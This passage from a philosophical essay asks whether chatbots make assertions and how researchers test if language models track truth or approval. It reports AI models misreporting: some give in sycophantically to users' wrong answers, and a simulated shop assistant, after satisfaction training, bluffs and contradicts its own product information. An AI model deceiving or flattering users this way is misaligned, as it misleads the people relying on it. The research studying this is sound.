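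Another option, which Mallory (2023) proposes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, is that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but users make believe that they mean something, as children make believe that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Users can learn about the world this way. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, chatbots differ from calculators only in being more convincing props. The objection assumes that chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are. Mallory would dispute this, so the objection needs support from evidence about how chatbots work.

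Williams and Bayne cite a study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is part of what one would expect if the models had something like beliefs.

Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call proto-assertion. When someone asks a toddler what she did today, she may answer "Zoo!" She barely understands what a zoo is, can't defend her claim and has little idea of what a reputation is. But she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Similarly, a child who can take a few unsteady steps is neither a walker nor simply a non-walker. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots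 are proto-asserters too, because they have some of the features of assertion, or have them to a limited degree, whereas the thermometer lacks nearly all of them.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have objected that nothing can be partly a speech act, any more than someone can partly bet. But the zoo example makes a sharp boundary look unlikely. The greater weakness of proto-assertion as a category is that its members can differ so much. A toddler minds when nobody believes her but can't give reasons, while a chatbot gives reasons fluently and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't mind being disbelieved. Williams and Bayne accept that toddlers and chatbots have different combinations of features. Knowing that both are proto-asserters therefore doesn't help a hearer much in working out what to expect from either.

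### Respect for the person who asks

Almotahari reaches a more negative conclusion. He reserves the word "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should. In such a conversation the speaker has "discursive respect" for her hearer, meaning that she is disposed to give proper weight to the hearer's aims in the conversation and to speak accordingly. The pleaser shows no such respect when she considers only what the chair would like to hear and ignores what the chair needs to find out.

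He argues that language models can't make assertions because they are incapable of discursive respect, which cooperative speech requires. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, and that requires being able to speak cooperatively. Liars and pleasers can make assertions because they have this ability, though they misuse it.

Almotahari argues from reciprocity that language models are incapable of discursive respect. If one person in a joint activity respects the other's aims, the other ought to do the same, or she is taking advantage. Someone who walks off while a friend is in the middle of a sentence owes the friend an apology or an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes the chatbot nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it respect in return,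 so it must have none. Almotahari suggests that the underlying difference is vulnerability, since being ignored can make a person, but not a chatbot, feel small.

The argument depends on the principle that discursive respect always creates a debt. Almotahari makes an exception for very young children, who needn't return the respect that adults show them. One might add another for machines. A system could be disposed to serve the user's aims, and she would owe it nothing because nothing she did could hurt it. Almotahari would answer that such a disposition wouldn't be discursive respect, because creating the debt is part of what makes respect important. But the user learns from the system because it is disposed to get things right for her, and whether she could hurt its feelings seems irrelevant to that.

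Almotahari also uses his conclusion to question whether language models understand what they produce. Following Dummett's comparison with chess, he argues that fully grasping what it is for a sentence to be true requires knowing how to use the idea of truth to regulate assertions. If language models don't know how to do that, it is unclear how they could know what a sentence means. He offers this as a challenge to enthusiasts rather than a proof.

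### Which accounts could a machine satisfy?

Before chatbots became common, Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, proposed testing each theory of assertion against machines. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what would make it true that SmartCredit asserts, and doesn't merely represent, that Lucie is a high risk. They sort theories into the four familiar families, based on norms, effects, causes and commitments. They predict that existing theories will prove too closely modelled on humans, and that a more abstract notion of assertion will fit machines. They leave the project to others, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category. Williams and Bayne are pessimistic about the project, since someone would have to develop the abstract theory and then show that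 it was better than the existing ones.

On a rough survey, chatbots fit some accounts of assertion better than others. Of the causal accounts, Pagin's is the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy, because it requires only declarative sentences of a kind that speakers normally produce partly because they are true. Frege's requires a belief and a wish to share it. A chatbot's answer can change what a user takes for granted, as Stalnaker's account describes, but it is a proposal only if something like an intention lies behind it. On Brandom's account, chatbots do much better than his parrot, because they can say what follows from their words. But the same model may defend a claim in one conversation and deny it in the next, so it is hard to say what it is committed to.

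On normative accounts, it is hard to say when a rule applies to a machine. If the machine has to understand the rule, experiments can help. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on Moore's paradox. They used 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it would make sense for Robin to say them sincerely. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet before adding her own comment. Acceptance then rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. For ordinary sentences it rose by only 15 and 6 points respectively, so the models weren't simply reacting to a familiar string of words.

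Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what it could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately which states a speaker might be in if she uttered a given sentence. The answers were inconsistent. When the evidence showed that something was true but the speaker believed it was false, the models would say only that it was false. Yet when they interpreted someone else's Moorean sentence, they accepted that she might be in this same state. Many of the models' written chains of reasoning named Moore and applied a remembered rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

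This counts against the idea that language models fully understand the norms of assertion. It matters less if a rule of assertion can apply to speakers who have never thought about it, as Williamson's can. Most people, for example, make assertions without ever having heard of Moore's paradox.

### Is training a sanction?

Fine-tuning can look like punishment, but it needn't involve the model expecting or disliking anything. When raters mark down a false answer, fine-tuning changes the numbers that determine the model's outputs, much as recalibration changes the thermometer, and the model then gives fewer answers of that kind. The threat of a fine, by contrast, makes a driver slow down because she expects the fine and doesn't want to pay it.

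Sanctions can also influence people who aren't thinking about them. A child whose parents scolded her for lying may grow up truthful by habit. But she disliked the scolding at the time, as Butlin and Viebahn's third condition requires. A machine would come closer to meeting this condition if it answered carefully because it foresaw that users would otherwise abandon it, and if being abandoned would frustrate one of its aims. Training alone doesn't show that a model has such foresight or aims.

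It also matters who imposes the sanction. Raters can change a model during training, but when a user later stops trusting a chatbot, the model usually stays the same, and any harm falls on the company that sells it.

The requirement looks less secure when we apply it to people. An engineer who is about to retire to a remote island may no longer care what anyone thinks of her, but if she tells the board that the bridge is unsafe, she has clearly asserted it. Butlin and Viebahn can account for this case, because losing credibility could be bad for her whether or not she minds. For example, if she smells smoke before she leaves, she will need her colleagues to believe her.

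A harder case is a dying man who says that the key is under the mat and dies a moment later. Being disbelieved can't harm him, and we can suppose that he doesn't care whether anyone finds the key. It would still be odd to deny that he told people where it was.

Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a speaker only needs the capacity to be sanctioned, which the dying man had for most of his life and no chatbot has ever had. This reply correctly implies that he can assert things, but it weakens the case for the requirement. If he can make an assertion when nobody can sanction him any longer, sanctions aren't what makes his utterance an assertion. The practice of assertion may still need sanctions to survive, as Marsili's point about reputation suggests, but a practice can survive even if some participants are exempt. Price's norm of truth could likewise apply to a speaker who doesn't care about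 approval, though it wouldn't motivate her.

Chess provides some support for each side. A chess program can make an illegal move without caring whether it wins, so a rule can apply to something that has no interests. But an arbiter can cancel an illegal move, whereas a false assertion is still an assertion. People enforce the rule against false assertion mainly through how they treat the speaker afterwards, and it isn't obvious how anyone could hold a chatbot to account. Still, the case of the dying man suggests that sanctions explain why people can rely on assertion in general, and that a speaker doesn't have to be subject to them to assert something.

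### What difference it makes to hearers

A woman who asks a chatbot when the pharmacy closes needs to know how often such answers are right, and whether this one would have been different if the pharmacy closed at a different time, just as she would if she asked a stranger in the street. She does not need to know whether the answer is an assertion, a proto-assertion or a prop in a game.

Courts can also decide who is liable for a chatbot's statements without deciding whether the chatbot asserts anything. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany that a medical practice was liable for misleading claims made by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A 2024 Canadian decision about a company's chatbot had the same outcome. DLA Piper takes the two cases as early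 signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The German ruling fits the view that the practice was speaking through a proxy, but it doesn't depend on that view, because a business can be liable for things that assert nothing, such as the food a restaurant serves.

The classification matters more when a hearer wants someone to answer to him personally. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the entitlements and commitments created by speech hold between particular speakers, so it is doubtful that assigning responsibility to a chatbot's owners can fill the responsibility gap. Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and he gets a yes when they are not. He may be able to sue the developer, but nobody there told him anything or knew that he had asked. If Moran is right about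 assurance, the man never received any, however confident the answer sounded.

He may also have trusted the answer for a reason that doesn't apply to a chatbot. A pharmacist who says two medicines are safe together risks her licence and reputation if she is wrong, and her customers can reasonably rely on that. A chatbot can produce the same sentence with nothing of its own at stake. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but one wrong answer among millions may hardly affect it.

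Training shapes what a chatbot says much as these motives shape what people say. If raters reward answers for being correct, the answers acquire the function, in Graham's sense, of informing people. If raters reward them for being agreeable, pleasing people becomes at least part of their function, and the chatbot resembles the pleaser more than the believer. It could resemble either one whether or not its sentences count as assertions.

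## How can one tell whether a language model follows truth or approval?

Developers fine-tune many chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers train the first model to give answers with higher predicted scores. This favours accurate answers when the raters know the right answer, but favours whatever looks right to them when they can't check.

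Suppose raters give 1 point to a confident answer, 0 if they notice that it is wrong, and half a point to "I don't know". A model's confident guesses are right 40 per cent of the time, and raters notice a quarter of the errors. On average, a guess then earns

1 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.85 points

Guessing scores better than admitting ignorance unless raters notice more than five in six errors. That threshold comes from invented numbers, but DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that real raters do prefer confident, courteous answers to hesitant ones. He gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer her package should arrive in three to five business days, though it has no access to tracking data.

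### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards what its user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which an answer must meet to count as sycophantic:

- The user expresses or implies a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of himself.
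- The answer shifts towards it.
- The shift reduces the answer's epistemic integrity, for example by omitting a needed correction, overstating certainty or leaving a doubtful premise unexamined.

Agreement alone doesn't meet the third condition. A chatbot can agree with a user who is right, change its answer in response to new evidence or sympathise with someone in distress without losing integrity. An answer can also be sycophantic without containing a clear factual error. In one example, a user complains that his adviser is overreacting and says the introduction to his paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply praises the introduction but suggests checking whether it explains the problem well. Another agrees that the adviser is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revisions. Only the second reply is sycophantic, because it replaces reasonable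 doubt with unwarranted certainty.

The second condition implies a comparison with what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no view, and a reader can't make that comparison from a single answer. A chatbot that behaved like the pleaser might tell the chair, correctly and with good evidence, that the bridge is safe. Li and colleagues count a loss of independence as a loss of integrity, so their definition can cover this case, but a reader could not detect it from the answer. In a small trial, three annotators applied the conditions to 48 items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue at all.

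### Asking with and without the user's opinion

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a language model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore easily compare its answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion, by asking each version in a new conversation. They can't do this with an engineer, who would remember the first question.

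In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason in writing before they answer. They used 462 questions about images that involved reading clocks, judging pathology slides, solving mathematical problems and avoiding racial stereotypes. They then repeated only the questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a message in favour of a wrong answer. The message took five forms: a flat statement, a belief, a firm conviction, a claim to authority and an appeal to what other people think.

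On average, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview adopted the wrong answer in 17.0 per cent of cases and Mistral-Small-4 in 59.6 per cent, with the other three models in between. In another version, the user objected only after the model had answered. Grok-4.2-Reasoning adopted the wrong answer much less often in this version (10.8 per cent instead of 36.9), but Claude-Sonnet-4.6 did so more often (51.2 per cent instead of 40.1).

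Flat statements had the greatest effect, averaging 57.9 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for claims to authority. This is surprising if the models were deferring to the user's status. Flat statements may have had more effect because they look like information about the problem, whereas "I believe" marks a claim as an opinion. If so, some of the influence would be what Deutsch and Gerard call informational, and the models' answers would reflect trust in the user more than flattery.

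Islam and colleagues also examined how the wrong answers arose. They took questions on which all five messages had led a model to the wrong answer, and replaced its reasoning under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They kept the user's message and had the model write only the final answer. This restored the right answer in 79.2 per cent of the mathematical cases but only 31.4 per cent of the pathology cases. In mathematics, at least, the user's claim seems to have caused wrong answers mainly by changing the model's reasoning.

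The comparison between models is rough, since there were only 127 questions that all five had answered correctly. Guessing may also have inflated the results for pathology, where the answers were yes or no. A model that guessed correctly the first time would be wrong half the time when asked again, whatever the user said. A more general limitation is that the user was always wrong. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish regard for truth from stubbornness. Researchers would also have to test how a model responds when it is wrong and the user is right.

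### The Bullshit Index

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure something different, namely how closely a model's claims follow its own beliefs. Their Bullshit Index turns Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth into a number:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

For each statement, the model has a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and it claims that the statement is either true or false. μ₁ is its average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. These quantities determine r, the correlation between belief and claim.

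A sincere speaker with definite beliefs has an r of 1 and a constant liar has an r of −1, so both have an index of 0. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to her beliefs has an index of 1. In the two-factor test, the engineer whose belief made a difference of 65 percentage points would have an index of 0.35 if her beliefs and the chair's wishes were evenly split. The index doesn't measure what the audience wants, so a high value doesn't show whether a speaker is trying to please anyone.

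Liang and colleagues estimate what a model believes by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it assigns to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. The "belief" is therefore another of the model's outputs, in response to a different question.

Their main experiment took place in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped customers choose between three products. The researchers varied whether the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told that it didn't, or told nothing either way. They compared the assistant before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

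| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the second row, the assistant bluffed, as the engineer does. In the third, it contradicted its own information, as a liar would. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues think the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth about the products, more than confused about them, because its multiple-choice answers had not deteriorated in the same way. Meanwhile, the share of answers given the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent.

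The trained model's claims still depended partly on the truth. It claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, down from 76 points before training.

A rise in the index doesn't always mean that beliefs have less control over claims. Imagine a speaker whose degrees of belief are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who calls a statement true whenever her confidence is above a certain threshold. Her beliefs determine everything she claims. For a threshold *t*, the correlation is √3 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)), so her index is

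1 − √3 × √(0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.13 with a threshold of 50 per cent

1 − √3 × √(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.48 with a threshold of 10 per cent

Lowering the threshold raises her index by more than the training raised the model's, but it makes her reckless rather than indifferent. Recklessness alone less naturally explains the table's last row, where the model had been told that the feature was absent.

The index also does not detect paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as Athanasius did on the river. Liang and colleagues measured this separately and found that the harm paltering did to customers' choices nearly doubled after training. Their training experiments used only two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and rewarded customers' satisfaction before they discovered what they had bought. Training that also rewards verified accuracy might have a different effect.

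### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of belief in a model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to use this activity to distinguish, for example, true statements from false ones. If a probe trained on ordinary facts still classified a claim as false when the model gave in to a user and agreed with it, that would be good evidence that the model represented the claim as false while asserting it.

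In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind usually worked well on the others. The researchers then asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time after introducing a user with relevant expertise who favoured a particular answer. When the model changed its answer to match the user's, they classified the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

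The probes almost completely failed on these answers. They ranked a randomly chosen honest answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on every kind of example, including the sycophantic ones, worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model does represent when it is being sycophantic, but mostly in a different way from how it represents other falsehoods.

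This conclusion assumes that the model was lying. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics, so the model may have come to represent the user's answer as true, much as some of Asch's subjects came to trust the group. An ordinary truth probe would then classify the new answer as true. The jointly trained probe's success doesn't settle the question, because that probe may have learned to recognise signs that the model is giving in to the user. It would help to repeat the experiment with a user whose preference isn't evidence, such as one who admits he chose his answer by tossing a coin.

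Probes trained on factual, logical, definitional and fictional truths did worse on sycophantic answers after the model was fine-tuned for chat. They scored 0.74 on answers from the version of the 70-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text, and 0.62 on answers from the chat version. Later training therefore changed how the model represents sycophantic answers, but we can't tell from these scores whether the model is lying or has been persuaded when it gives them.

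Sycophancy may also take more than one form inside a model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguished factual sycophancy, in which a model goes from correcting a user's false claim to accepting it, from opinion sycophancy, in which it goes from neutrality to endorsing the user's opinion. They trained probes to recognise one form and tested them on both, using the same kind of score as Ying and colleagues.

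| Form used for training | Form used for testing | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about false claims and sycophancy about opinions similarly, while Llama represents them more separately. A detector developed for false claims could therefore catch flattery about opinions in Gemma but miss it in Llama. When Baez and colleagues altered Llama's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, adjusting for the two forms separately reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent when they used a single adjustment for both.

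These results are better evidence of sycophancy than of insincerity, because a model that moves from neutrality to agreement needn't contradict anything it believed. A different model, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the opening exchange of every conversation, including the assistant's first reply, so when Gemma or Llama gave in, it abandoned a position it had not produced itself.

### Which norm do models expect speakers to follow?

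In their study of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues examined the standards language models apply to people's assertions. They compared the belief norm, which permits speakers to assert only what they believe, with the justification norm, which permits them to assert only what their evidence supports.

The norms conflict when a woman on a glass skywalk has seen the engineering evidence that it is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. The justification norm allows her to say that the skywalk is safe, while the belief norm allows her to say that it isn't. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations, some with conflicts like this one, and asked each model to rate how likely the speaker was to say each of four sentences. Ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku models matched the belief norm best. Ratings from the K2-Horizon models matched both norms equally well when the models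 reasoned before answering.

The results don't show that most of the models treat belief as the rule for assertion. The models rated how likely the speaker was to say something, and people usually say what they believe, whether or not they should. The study also left out the knowledge norm, so it can't show whether that norm would have fitted better.

The models were also often inconsistent about Moorean sentences. When they reasoned first, they accepted such a sentence in 27 to 58 per cent, depending on the model family, of the situations where, by their own ratings, no speaker would have said it.

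Even a consistent grasp of the norm would not show that a model follows it. The questions were all about a character called Robin, and a model might expect Robin to say what she believes but still tell its own user what he wants to hear. Testing the same models for sycophancy would show whether those that grasp the norm also tend to follow it.

### Does a stable internal state count as belief?

By Searle's criterion, a model's output is sincere only if the model believes what it expresses. Researchers applying this criterion need to say what would count as belief in a model, and their answers affect whether a model is insincere when it gives in to a user.

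*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural criterion for belief, similar to one Schwitzgebel proposed. A model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or a similar one, when asked directly. By this criterion, a model whose answer depends on the user's opinion has no belief about the matter, so it is closer to bluffing than to lying.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way of measuring the strength of a model's belief, or credence. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the model might say yes, which gives as(p), and all the ways in which it might say no, which gives ds(p). The credence is

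cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

One measure of a model's credence in a proposition ignores evasions and divides the chance that the model agrees by the chance that it either agrees or disagrees. If a model has a 42 per cent chance of agreeing, an 18 per cent chance of disagreeing and a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the question, its credence is 0.42/0.60, or 70 per cent. The measure works for any proposition. But if researchers apply it after the user has given an opinion, the measured credence will tend to match the model's answer, and nearly every case of giving in to the user will look sincere.

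A model's wording also has to match its confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but states every answer without expressing doubt. Its confidence is accurate, but its wording misleads users, as Nadia's neighbour might be misled about the pharmacy.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs in a model's internal states, partly because methods that work on people don't work on models. For example, nobody can pay a model a franc for each correct answer, since it can't receive the money and may not care about it. They hold that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements, which are roughly accuracy (it marks true sentences as true), coherence (it fits together logically), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (it helps determine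 what the model outputs).

Experiments by Ying and colleagues suggest that uniformity and use are hard to achieve together. They found patterns of activity that distinguished truth from falsehood on every subject they tested, but strengthening one of them in a smaller Llama model made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers. Strengthening most of the patterns specific to one subject improved the model's answers a little, but those patterns did not carry over to other subjects. The general patterns therefore did better on uniformity, and the specific ones did better on use. The effects were small, and Herrmann and Levinstein treat their requirements as matters of degree, so this is only weak evidence against the model having beliefs.

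Hofweber and colleagues also require that a belief be defective if it is false, which a daydream need not be. No probe can check whether a state meets this requirement. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to help with prediction, and a false state that predicted the text well would still serve that purpose. Fine-tuning for truthfulness could change what the states are supposed to do and so turn them into beliefs.

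Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution challenges this argument. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for being right, yet humans have beliefs. If tracking the truth as a means to survival is enough for belief in people, it is unclear why tracking it as a means to prediction couldn't be enough in a model. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why the two cases differ. Until they do, it seems better to ask whether a state tracks the truth and guides the model's answers than to ask what the training was for.

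Researchers could compare the model's words with a state that did both and stayed the same when a user voiced an opinion that provided no evidence. If the words followed the state, researchers would have good reason to call the output sincere in Searle's sense. Moran's and Stokke's criteria require more, because they concern what a speaker takes herself to believe or consciously believes, which none of these tests measures.

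### Training against sycophancy

Li and colleagues suggest that training should give less weight to user satisfaction and reward models for disagreeing when they should. But someone still has to decide when a model should disagree, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reflect what raters believe is true rather than what is true.

Suppose raters are wrong about five questions in a hundred. A model that always answers truthfully scores 95, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe scores 100. Training therefore slightly favours the second model, unless the raters' mistakes are harder to learn than the facts. The second model would be following the raters' approval even if it never flattered a user, and it would pass any test that the same raters marked.

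Researchers could tell the two models apart by asking questions they know the raters get wrong. They could also change what the raters seem to prefer while keeping the facts the same, for example by stating in the instructions that the graders like models to challenge users. A model that then began to contradict users who were right would have learned to please the graders.

A model's habits can outlast the pressure that produced them, like the etiquette of Goffman's recruit, since most conversations with users bring it no reward at the time. Researchers can test whether its answers still depend on what someone would like to hear. If they didn't, it would matter less that they originated in a search for approval.
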